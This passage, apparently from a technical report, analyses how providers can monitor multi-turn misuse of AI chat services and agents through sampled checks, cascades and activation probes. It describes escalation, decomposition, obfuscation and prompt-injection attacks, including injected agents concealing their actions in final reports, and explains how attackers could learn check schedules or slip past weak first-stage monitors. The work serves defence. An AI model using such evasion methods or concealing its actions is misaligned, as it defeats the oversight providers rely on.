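Suppose an attack contains $k$ revealing turns, meaning turns that a monitor could recognise as suspicious without reading the others. The monitor checks each turn with probability $p$, and when it checks a revealing turn, it recognises it with probability $d$. It therefore catches any one revealing turn with probability $pd$ and misses it with probability $1 - pd$. The attack gets through only if the monitor misses all $k$ turns, so the chance of detection is

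$$1 - (1 - pd)^k$$

If an attack has six revealing turns and the monitor recognises 30% of the revealing turns it reads, checking every turn catches 88% of attacks, while checking one turn in five catches 31%.

| Share of revealing turns the monitor recognises | Every turn | One turn in two | One in five | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 98% | 74% | 47% |
| 30% | 88% | 62% | 31% | 17% |
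| 3% | 17% | 9% | 4% | 2% |

Because $p$ and $d$ appear only as a product, a provider can use the formula to compare a weak monitor on every turn with a strong one on a few. The weak monitor catches 88% of these attacks when it checks every turn, more than the 74% that a perfect monitor catches when it checks one turn in five. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token read as Claude Haiku 5.5, so for the price of running Haiku on every turn, a provider could run Fable on one turn in 80. Even if Fable never made a mistake, it would catch only 7% of the attacks at that rate.

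The number of turns that reveal an attack depends on the monitor as well as the attack. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested small classifiers on 500 escalating conversations, each five turns long, that ended with the forbidden request word for word. One classifier flagged every conversation, with a median detection at the second turn. Another relied mostly on the last turn, and an attacker who stopped one turn earlier would have evaded it in 71% of conversations.

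If only the last turn reveals the attack, checking one turn in five catches at most 20% of attacks. If the monitor can recognise the attack from any one of the last four turns, the maximum rises to 59%. The first classifier's perfect score is partly due to the template the researchers used to write the conversations, so an attacker who varied the wording would probably leave fewer revealing turns.

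In a good decomposition attack, $d$ is close to zero, and no sampling rate helps much. The last row of the table uses 3%, roughly the rate at which guard models flagged the harmless-looking subtasks in DecompBench. Checking every turn instead of one in ten would raise detection from 2% to 17%, but the provider would pay ten times as much. If the monitor also flags 3% of ordinary turns, a harmless six-turn conversation is just as likely to be flagged, so a flag would not help identify attacks.

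The formula also assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, but misses, like false alarms, tend to cluster because one attacker's turns usually share a style and a subject. The three cases below all have six revealing turns and an average recognition rate of 30%.

| How recognition varies between attacks | Every turn | One turn in five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of turns in every attack | 88% | 31% |
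| 60% of turns in half the attacks, none in the rest | 50% | 27% |
| Every turn in 30% of attacks, none in the rest | 30% | 22% |

Correlated mistakes lower detection at both rates, but they lower it more when checks are frequent, because the extra checks mostly repeat the same mistake. In the last case, sampling loses only about a quarter of the detections, compared with nearly two-thirds in the first. A provider therefore can't use an average per-turn rate to predict how many detections it will lose by sampling. It has to run the monitor on whole attacks and count how many the monitor catches at each sampling rate.

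### Sampled checks that read the whole conversation

When the monitor reads the whole conversation at each check, the main drawback of sampling is delayed detection, because the next check includes any skipped turns.

Suppose the conversation first contains enough evidence at turn $T$. If the monitor checks each turn at random with probability $p$, the chance that it waits exactly $w$ more turns is $(1-p)^w\,p$, and the average wait is

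$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If a monitor checks each turn at random with a probability of one in five, the wait from a given turn to the first check at or after it averages four turns. If the monitor checks every fifth turn on a fixed schedule, the wait is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 turns, so it averages two and never exceeds four.

Whether the delay matters depends on how soon the harm follows. Suppose a check would still be in time at any of $h$ turns, including turn $T$. The random schedule checks at least one of those turns with probability $1-(1-p)^h$, and a fixed schedule that checks every $m$-th turn does so with probability $\min(h/m, 1)$.

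| Turns in which a check is in time | Random, one in five | Fixed, every fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 49% | 60% |
| 5 | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 100% |

The median harm window in the decomposition attacks that Pramod and colleagues built was 10 messages, or two to three turns at about four messages per turn. Checking one turn in five would check at least one turn in such a window 36% to 60% of the time. The odds of stopping the harm are probably better, because these attacks often contain suspicious preparation before the window opens.

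Prompt injection leaves much less time. The median window is two messages, both in the same turn: the agent's decision to obey the injected instruction and the tool call that carries it out. Checking one turn in five would come in time in at most 20% of cases, and a check run only after each turn ends would always be too late.

A late check can still prevent part of the harm. In the simulated phishing run, a monitor that read everything at messages 20, 40 and 60 would see the draft of the deceptive email at its first check. If it didn't flag the draft, its next check, at message 40, would come after the agent had sent the email to employees (message 32) but before the agent logged in with a stolen password (message 51) and mailed out the company's data (message 68).

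These estimates assume that the monitor detects the attack at its first check after turn $T$. If that check misses the attack, the next one is likely to miss it too, because most of the text is the same. Two whole-context checks close together are therefore less likely to catch the attack than two that are several turns apart.

### Fixed or random schedules

If the attacker doesn't know when the checks come, a fixed schedule does at least as well as a random one in every row above. It also does slightly better when each check reads one turn. If the six revealing turns in the earlier example are consecutive, checking every fifth turn catches 34% of attacks, compared with 31% for random checks at the same rate.

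An attacker who knows a fixed schedule of checks can avoid them entirely. If the monitor reads only every fifth turn, the attacker can ask ordinary questions on those turns and the revealing ones in between. If it reads the whole conversation every fifth turn, the attacker can stop after four turns and start a new conversation. If the checks are random, the attacker can't be sure that any turn will go unchecked.

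Attackers may be able to work out the checking schedule by experiment. A check that holds the reply until it finishes can add a noticeable delay, which would show when the monitor runs. An attacker could also repeat a mildly forbidden request at different turns and note when the service blocks it.

Outside AI, people who are inspected learn when to expect inspections. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment in which inspectors enforced a ban on selling hake. When visits were frequent and predictable, vendors hid the fish about 3.5 times as often as under any other combination of frequency and predictability. Where visits were predictable, vendors also froze fish more often in the second half of the month (10%) than in the first (7.2%). Frequent visits gave them more chances to learn the pattern, so adding checks on a fixed schedule can help an attacker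 learn to avoid them.

A schedule can be predictable even if nobody announces it. Inspectors of American nursing homes usually arrive without warning, but at fairly regular intervals. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that the homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached, and that patient survival followed the same pattern.

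The best schedule also depends on what the inspector wants. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that inspects a firm whose quality changes over time. If the regulator mainly wants to give the firm a reason to behave well, the best policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. If it mainly wants information, regular inspections are better, because a random one may come when little has changed since the last. When both matter, the regulator should wait a fixed period after each inspection, then inspect some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

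A provider can therefore check at regular intervals to measure how its service is used, but it needs some randomness to catch attackers who adapt. If the monitor checks one randomly chosen turn in each block of five, the average wait is 2.4 turns and the longest is eight, compared with an average of four turns for fully random checks. An attacker who notices a check knows that the rest of the block won't be checked, so this schedule works best when the checks run silently.

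### Sampling turns or whole conversations

A provider can also check every turn of some conversations and ignore the others, but this usually catches fewer attacks for the same amount of reading. In the example with six revealing turns and 30% recognition, checking one turn in five in every conversation catches 31% of attacks, while checking every turn in one conversation in five catches about 18% (a fifth of 88%). It is better to spread checks across conversations because the first few checks in each one add the most.

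The gap is larger for whole-context checks. Suppose the evidence is complete at turn 15 of a 20-turn attack, and the monitor can recognise 94% of attacks from that point on. Checking each turn with 20% probability gives a 74% chance of at least one check in the last six turns, so it catches about 69% of attacks. Checking every turn in a random 20% of conversations catches about 19%. Both methods process the same number of tokens on average, though prompt caching makes the second cheaper.

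One advantage of sampling whole conversations is that each sampled conversation gets a complete and prompt check. If the sampling is random, the provider can estimate how common misuse is across the service by multiplying the number of confirmed cases by five, after allowing for the monitor's misses. The complete records also show how attacks develop. The four in five harmless conversations that are not sampled have no risk of a false alarm.

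An attacker who tries repeatedly gives the provider more chances to catch them. If the monitor samples a fifth of conversations and recognises 94% of the attacks it reads, it will probably miss any single attack but will catch 88% of attackers within ten attempts. This helps only if the provider can act against the attacker after the first detection.

### Checks on the last answer

Checking the last answer can stop a gradual escalation if the monitor detects the forbidden text and the service withholds the answer until the check finishes.

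If a monitor blocks only the final output, the attacker still has the earlier answers. Because the steps are small, the next-to-last answer may contain most of what the attacker wanted. The attacker can also keep the conversation and try a different last step. The monitor may also miss the harmful text, as Google's output filter usually did in the manual Crescendo tests.

In an ordinary chat, the provider doesn't know which answer is the last until the user stops writing. It can check every answer in case it is the last, which amounts to a per-turn check on answers. Or it can wait until the user has been inactive for a while, but by then the user has already received every answer. A final-output check makes more sense when the work has a clear end, such as a finished report or code that an agent is about to add to a shared project.

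A check on only the last answer may miss a decomposition attack, because that answer deals only with the last sub-request. Sometimes an earlier sub-request matters more. In 103 of the 582 harmful tasks that Pramod and colleagues used, the goal became achievable one to six requests before the end. An attacker can also make the last request unimportant in any conversation by finishing with a harmless question.

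An agent's last message may also leave out what the agent did. In the phishing run, the agent begins its last message by reporting that it has compiled findings from financial documents, which sounds like ordinary office work. In the prompt-injection runs, the researchers told the model that wrote the agent's messages never to mention the injected task after completing it. A monitor that reads only the last message in those runs would have no direct evidence of the attack.

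### Reading the whole conversation once at the end

Checking the whole conversation at the end can find attacks that a check of only the last answer misses, because the monitor reads all the sub-requests together. If the monitor also receives the tool calls, it can check what the agent did. But a check at the end can't prevent harm that happened during the conversation.

| Attack | Last answer alone | Whole conversation, once at the end |
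|---|---|---|
| Escalation that ends in forbidden text | Can catch it, and block it if the service holds the answer back | Can catch it after delivery |
| Escalation followed by a harmless question | Misses it | Can catch it after delivery |
| Decomposition in one conversation | Usually misses it | Can catch it after delivery |
| Harmful tool call that the agent doesn't report | Misses it | Can catch it afterwards if the view includes tool calls |

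A single check at the end won't necessarily have the high recall of the whole-context monitors in the last section, because those monitors had many chances to detect each attack instead of one. But a single check also has only one chance to raise a false alarm.

A checker should also see the model's answers. The two guard models that Subramanian and colleagues tested on other researchers' data missed most of the attacks, but they read each conversation only up to the last user message. They weren't also tested with the final answer included, so the results don't show how many more attacks they would have caught with it.

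Some detectors lose accuracy when they score a long conversation as a whole, as the gradient detector in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* did. A provider could run such a detector on each turn separately after the conversation ends and keep the highest score.

Other detectors can't read all of a long conversation. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) combined several small classifiers that accept at most 512 tokens, barely one turn of the 500-token example. The researchers cut longer conversations to that length. With nine classifiers, the detector reached an F1 of 0.70, although none of them had trained on conversations. When such a detector scores a long conversation, the score covers only a fragment, even if it is labeled a "full-conversation" score.

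### Can occasional checks deter attackers?

Sampling can also deter attacks. Researchers study this with inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources faces an opponent who decides whether to break the rules. They have applied these models to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion.

The simplest version compares the gain from cheating with the expected penalty. In the model of Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, a person who makes a false claim receives a payment and, if an audit follows, pays a penalty. Cheating is worthwhile if

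$$\text{payment} - q \times \text{penalty} > 0$$

where $q$ is the chance of being caught. One of their examples is Virginia's toll roads, where an evading driver owes the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll, the total can reach $105, so catching a little more than one evader in 21 is enough to make evasion a losing bet.

A chat service can apply the same reasoning. Suppose an attacker values some forbidden material at $100, and the provider closes the account of anyone it catches. The account is worth what the attacker would lose by replacing it. If the monitor blocks the answer, the attacker doesn't get the material and also loses the account, but if it finds the attack only after delivery, the attacker loses only the account.

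| Value of the account to the attacker | Detection needed if checks block the answer | Detection needed if checks come after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | No rate is enough |
| $100 | 50% | 100% |
| $400 | 20% | 25% |
| $900 | 10% | 11% |

These are detection rates, so the provider has to check more often than this if its monitor misses some of the attacks it reads. A monitor that recognises half the attacks it reads would have to read 40% of all attacks to catch 20%. If it recognises only 3%, as when an attack is decomposed well, the total loss would have to be at least 33 times the gain even if the monitor read everything.

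A heavier penalty therefore lets the provider check less often, but only if it keeps to the lower rate. Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help an inspector who commits to an audit policy in advance. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a different case, in which the auditor also responds to incentives. They model one AI system that is tempted to give persuasive wrong answers and another that decides whether to audit them. In equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, the audit rate is

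$$\frac{\text{temptation to misbehave}}{\text{reward for good behaviour} - \text{penalty score}}$$

The penalty score is normally negative, so a harsher penalty makes the denominator larger and the audit rate lower. The rate of misbehaviour doesn't change, because it depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. The same could happen to a provider that cut its checks whenever they found little. To keep the benefit of a strong penalty, the provider has to keep checking even when almost everyone is behaving.

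Attacks that take several steps need a more detailed model. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), von Stengel analysed an inspector who spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The opponent can break the rules several times, and the last violation may be the most valuable, as when a thief finally has enough nuclear material for a bomb. Each inspection reveals only what happens in that period, so the inspector resembles a monitor that reads one turn at a time and always recognises a harmful step.

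When being caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, the inspector should make every possible set of inspection dates equally likely. For four checks in 20 turns, an attacker who needs six harmful steps would complete them all with probability

$$\binom{14}{4} \Big/ \binom{20}{4} \approx 21\%$$

If the monitor instead checked each turn with a separate one-in-five chance, the attacker would succeed 26% of the time, because some conversations would by chance get very few checks. Checking exactly four randomly chosen turns avoids this. The opponent in von Stengel's game can see and count the inspections, but on average gains nothing from it.

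This result depends on a fixed game length. In a chat, the attacker decides when to stop, and one who had counted four checks could safely continue past turn 20. The same problem appears in von Stengel's game when the inspector announces a random schedule and violations carry a penalty. The opponent then obeys the rules until no inspections remain. For a conversation with no set length, a constant chance of a check at every turn is safer because the checks never run out.

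An attacker who can open a new account for free faces almost no further penalty when caught. If each attempt has a 21% chance of success, the attacker will need about five accounts on average. Checking every turn with the weaker monitor from the first example, which recognises 30% of revealing turns, would raise that to between eight and nine. In both cases, the checks delay the attack but give the attacker no reason to stop trying.

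Closing an account deters an attacker only if they lose something that a new account doesn't replace. That could be a verified identity, a payment method the provider won't accept again, or access earned through a long record of legitimate use. The provider must also be able to recognise the attacker when they return. Otherwise, even with a very high audit rate, a determined attacker has little to lose by trying again.

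## How can every turn be checked in context at low cost?

Sampling saves money by leaving some turns unread. A provider can also save money with a cascade, which runs a cheap check at every turn and an expensive one only when the cheap check finds something suspicious. The cheap check can have a low threshold because its flag triggers the expensive check rather than blocking the user.

### What a cascade costs and what it can miss

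Suppose the cheap check costs $c_1$, the expensive check costs $c_2$, and the cheap check escalates a fraction $f$ of turns. A turn that stops at the first stage costs $c_1$, and one that goes on to the second costs $c_1 + c_2$. The expected cost per turn is therefore

$$(1-f)\,c_1 + f\,(c_1 + c_2) = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Because attacks are rare, nearly everything the first stage escalates is harmless, so $f$ is close to its false-positive rate.

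In the earlier example of a million 20-turn conversations, Claude Haiku 5.5 could read the whole context at every turn for $2,200 with caching. Suppose it escalates 1% of turns to Claude Fable 5.2, which reads the conversation so far without caching. The second stage adds about 1% of $840,000, or $8,400, which is almost four times the cost of the first stage. The total of $10,600 is still less than a tenth of the $119,000 that Fable would cost at every turn with caching.

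A cascade can also reduce false alarms, because it flags a harmless conversation only if both stages misjudge it. Suppose the first stage escalates 90% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones, and the second stage confirms 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. The cascade then catches 81% of harmful conversations and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, about one flag in 13 is correct, compared with one in 112 for the single monitor in the earlier base-rate example.

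The price is a limit on recall. If $H$ stands for a harmful conversation, the recall of the cascade is

$$R = P(\text{stage 1 escalates} \mid H) \times P(\text{stage 2 flags} \mid \text{stage 1 escalates}, H)$$

The second factor can't exceed 1, so the cascade can't catch a larger share of attacks than the first stage escalates, however good the second monitor is. If the first stage misses an attack at one turn, it can still escalate at a later one, but an early escalation helps only if the evidence has already appeared.

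This limit is severe for decomposition attacks if the first stage reads one message at a time. If any of the guard models tested on DecompBench were used as the first stage, at least 79% of the split tasks would never reach the second. A cascade against such attacks therefore needs a first stage that also considers the context. A provider can also escalate a small share of traffic at random, so that an attack the first stage always misses still has some chance of reaching the second.

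### Why separate checks on inputs and answers failed

Anthropic arrived at a cascade through successive versions of its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used two guard models. One checked the user's input, and the other checked only the model's answer, scoring it token by token so that it could stop the answer partway through. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

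In automated tests on chemical weapons, the classifiers raised the share of attacks blocked from 14% to 95%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that further testing revealed two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text and has the model put them together. The input classifier finds no forbidden request because the model hasn't assembled it yet. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings. The answer looks harmless to the output classifier, which doesn't see the input that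 explains the disguise.

Both attacks can fit into a single message, but like an attack spread across turns, they defeat the monitor because each part looks harmless on its own.

These tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 32.3% under one attack that split the request and disguised the answer, and 49% under another. The variation worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that preserve even more of the model's capability.

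They replaced both guard models with an "exchange classifier". It reads the input, then the answer in small batches as the model writes it, always in the context of the conversation. A split request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it, and a code word is easier to interpret beside the message that defined it. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, because a model the size of Claude Haiku now read the answers instead of a smaller one.

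To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for attacks that worked on eight forbidden questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got the model to answer more than five of them, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
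|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade led by a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a 2.2-fold improvement from the first system to the second, although their own rates give about 2.1. The counts are too small to establish either figure. If the 15 vulnerabilities were distributed at random across all the queries, the second campaign would contain two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models. The explanation of why the exchange classifier should work better is stronger evidence than the count.

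### From 50% more computing to about 1%

The next version put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The smaller model cost about a third as much to run, and the researchers set its threshold so that it escalated the vast majority of known attacks. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If the second classifier costs 1 unit, the formula gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

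so the cascade costs 57% less than running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the remaining cost. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the original exchange classifier, but a newer, better-engineered second-stage model had already cut the cost by a factor of three.

The first stage used most of the remaining compute, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced it with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal computations of the model it monitors. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The formula then gives about 0.055 units instead of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving they report.

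For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the second classifier's at 0.45. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, the system scored requests without blocking any, and it would have refused 0.05% of them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4's traffic. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computing, because the same second-stage classifier would make up more of the total.

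Testers spent about 1,700 hours on this last system and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found an attack that answered all eight questions in enough detail. This suggests that cutting computation more than 40-fold didn't create an obvious weakness. The lower rate of discoveries doesn't show that the probe made the system safer than the exchange classifier, because one more discovery would have doubled the rate, and Anthropic had by then replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards.

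How well the system handles multi-turn attacks is less certain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the number of queries and hours but doesn't report how many attempts took more than one turn. Testers of the first version told Sharma and colleagues that they had tried gradual escalation and decomposition, among many other methods, but the paper doesn't report what share of attempts used either. In the most successful reports from that round, testers mostly reworded questions to look harmless or drew out very long answers that gained points from the automated grader.

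The tests also measured only whether people could extract forbidden answers. In a decomposition attack where every answer is permitted, these classifiers might have nothing to block.

### How activation probes work

As a language model reads a conversation, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. If $h_t$ is the list for token $t$, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant, the score is

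$$s_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway to write its answer, so the provider pays only for the multiplication. In an example that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give, a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

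Probes suit multi-turn monitoring because each token's activations depend on all the text before it. A probe that scores turn 12 can pick up the influence of the first eleven turns without reprocessing them. However, the model may not represent the danger in a form the probe can detect. Only a company that runs the model can use this method, because developers who use the model through an API don't receive its activations.

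The token scores still have to become one score for the conversation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested two ways of doing this in 2025. A plain average did badly on long texts, because a short dangerous passage barely changes it. An exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens the most weight, did much better:

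$$E_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,E_{t-1}$$

The final score is the highest value that $E_t$ reaches. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token conversation score 1 and all the others score 0. The plain average is 0.001, but the moving average peaks at 0.999. A single stray token with a score of 1 would raise the moving average only to 0.5.

With this method, the probe detected requests for help with biological weapons about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer to classify prompts worked better, matching a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size, but it takes more compute than a probe. Using either method as the first stage of a cascade cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

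Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that nobody had attacked these detectors directly. They made most of their test attacks by disguising a fixed set of dangerous questions, and the rest came from people trying to beat other classifiers on other models. The detectors also check only prompts, not answers. A cascade is an obvious target for an adaptive attacker, because the strong second stage never checks a prompt that the weak first stage has passed as safe. On their fixed test set, some cascades did better than the second-stage classifier alone, because the first stage screened out more false alarms than real attacks. That advantage could disappear once attackers learn to get past the first stage. The later 1,700 hours of testing partly address this concern, because those testers faced a system with a probe as its first stage.

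The later probe also needed a different training method. Each training example had one label for the whole exchange, but a probe that runs while the model writes has to score unfinished text. Ordinary training would teach it to give high scores to every harmless opening that preceded something harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight in training to the passages with the highest harm scores, so that the probe could still score harmless openings as harmless.

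On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, this probe almost matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either alone. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's than the mistakes of two separate classifiers did with each other. But the probe wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Google has also deployed probes to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, immediately flags those that score above the upper one, and has a language model judge only the rest. One such cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The limit on recall still applies, because an attack that scores below the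 lower threshold gets no second check.

Kramár and colleagues found, however, that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, and they had to redesign the probes to pick out the highest-scoring tokens. They included multi-turn conversations in the training data but say they still haven't fully solved the problem of new kinds of multi-turn conversation and jailbreak. Their methods also did little to lower the success rate of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

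### A gate for agents

An agent's actions are more definite than the wording of a chat, which gives a first stage something clearer to check. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) built a gate from fixed rules that need no language model at run time. Some rules check the action the agent is about to take, such as a command that deletes files. Others check for a sequence of steps that would look ordinary on their own, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out.

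When one of the gate's rules matches an action, the auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the agent's task and recent history before the action goes ahead. It rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones flag the run. The researchers used a language model to improve the gate's rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, then tested the result on 149 recorded runs of workplace agents.

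| Set-up | Recall | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than the full audit and halved the false-positive rate, but it caught seven fewer of the 81 unsafe runs. It missed ten runs that the full audit caught, though it also caught three that the full audit missed. In five of the ten missed runs, the gate skipped the action that mattered. Two of the skipped actions were clicks in a web browser, which the recordings identified only by number, so the gate couldn't identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

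In the untuned version, the gate still sent most actions to the auditor, but the system caught only 37% of unsafe runs, so the auditor's instructions were probably a larger problem than the skipped actions. Tuning didn't reliably reduce false alarms, which rose from 12.1% to 24.2% on a separate validation set.

Some of the recall was unplanned, because Anthropic's own safeguards sometimes stopped Sonnet from processing a recording that contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 rested on a refusal alone. Without refusal-only detections, recall could be as low as 55.6% for the tuned system and 64.2% for the full audit. A cautious provider could reasonably treat refusals as flags, but its recall would then depend on another company's filter, which could change without notice.

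### How can a cascade keep to a budget?

The cost of a cascade depends on how much the first stage escalates, which a provider can't predict exactly. An earlier method collected a batch of inputs and sent a fixed number of them to the expensive monitor, choosing those with the least certain probe scores. That fixes the cost, but the provider has to wait for the batch and run the full number of checks even when they don't help.

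Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, decide on each input as it arrives. They train a second probe to predict how much the expensive monitor, which they call the expert, would improve the answer. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, this "delegation value" is

$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x)$$

The value is positive when the expert gives the correct label a higher probability than the first probe does. Uncertainty is a poor substitute because the first probe can be confidently wrong. In one of the paper's examples, it confidently rated a conversation about damaging someone's car as low-stakes. An uncertainty rule would not have sent that conversation to the expert. The delegation probe did, and the expert corrected the rating. In another example, the first probe correctly rated a medical scan report as low-stakes, but the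 expert would have rated it incorrectly.

The system escalates an input when its predicted delegation value exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers try candidates on held-out inputs, starting with the strictest. For each candidate, they run a statistical test of whether its true escalation rate could exceed the budget, and they stop at the first one that fails. From those that passed, they choose the one with the best detection.

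Suppose the budget is 30% of inputs, the sample has 500 inputs, and the provider accepts a 10% chance of choosing a threshold that exceeds the budget. A candidate threshold passes only if it escalates at most about 136 of the 500 inputs, or 27%. The gap between 27% and 30% allows for chance variation in the sample. In 500 repeated trials with a 30% budget, the full method exceeded the budget 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the expert.

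The method raised AUC by 4 percentage points over the batch method when it had a strong expert and a budget of 35%. When the expert was worse than the probe on average, the method escalated no more than about 35% of inputs, even with a budget of 80%.

The guarantee assumes that the sample and the live inputs are independent draws from the same population. Real traffic often breaks this assumption because the turns of one conversation resemble each other, a news event can change what thousands of people ask about within a day, and attackers change their methods. The guarantee also covers only the average rate of escalation, so a busy hour could still overload the expert.

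A cascade can stay within its budget and still miss attacks. Pona and colleagues offer a second version that guarantees a minimum accuracy and lets the cost vary. It relies on the same assumption, however, and in trials with a target of 80% accuracy, it found an acceptable threshold only 66% of the time. Their tests used conversations labelled as high-stakes or low-stakes, not multi-turn attacks, so a provider would have to measure recall on attacks separately.

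### Reading only the user's messages

A cascade saves money by running the expensive check less often. Another approach is to shorten the monitor's input so that checking the whole conversation costs less. The simplest version drops the model's replies and keeps the user's messages.

A user's messages provide useful context when the monitor reads them together. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared a detector that read only the newest user message with the same detector reading all the user's messages so far. Reading all the messages raised accuracy per conversation from 77% to 89% and lowered the false-positive rate from 51% to 22%, which is still far too high for automatic blocking.

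Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, went further and trained guard models on this shorter form. M2S, short for "multi-turn to single-turn", copies the user's messages into a single list and discards everything else. In the best case, this cut the average conversation from 3,231 tokens to 173 and raised recall from 54.9% to 93.8%.

That result came from one guard model and one list format. The table shows recall for all three models Kim tested, each trained and tested on the same format.

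| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | List laid out as computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Changing the list's bullets to numbers cut Qwen3Guard's recall from 93.8% to 33.6%, although the words stayed the same. A method that had captured the meaning of the conversations shouldn't be so sensitive to punctuation. Qwen3Guard also had a weak starting point. Its full-conversation version scored exactly 54.9% in all three training runs, while the other models' scores varied, so training may have had little effect on it.

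Kim gives no false-positive rate for this test, so the 93.8% could be partly due to the model flagging too much. A smaller test of Llama Guard did include harmless conversations, and the bulleted list gave 98% recall with 1.1% false positives. But the same model and format caught only 24% of attacks in the larger test, so results from the smaller test are a poor predictor of performance on new kinds of attack.

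The method misses anything that appears only in the model's replies. If a user asks the model to expand on "the second point", the list doesn't show what that point was. Kim acknowledges that a reply may show the model starting to comply with a harmful request. Crescendo is a particular concern because it builds on the model's own words, and it defeated the gradient detector, which also read only the user's messages.

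Dropping the model's replies may also save less than it appears to. Suppose each of the 20 turns in the earlier example has 100 tokens from the user and 400 from the model. A monitor that reads all the user messages so far at every turn reads 21,000 tokens in total, which costs $2,100 per million conversations at Haiku's ordinary price. Reading everything with caching costs $2,200. Dropping the replies therefore makes most sense where caching doesn't work, for instance because users take too long to answer, or where the guard model can't handle long texts. It also greatly reduces the number of tokens needed for training. Kim's training set took 169,000 tokens in compressed form, compared with 15.7 million for full conversations, partly because nobody had to generate replies for the attack scripts.

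### Reading each message once

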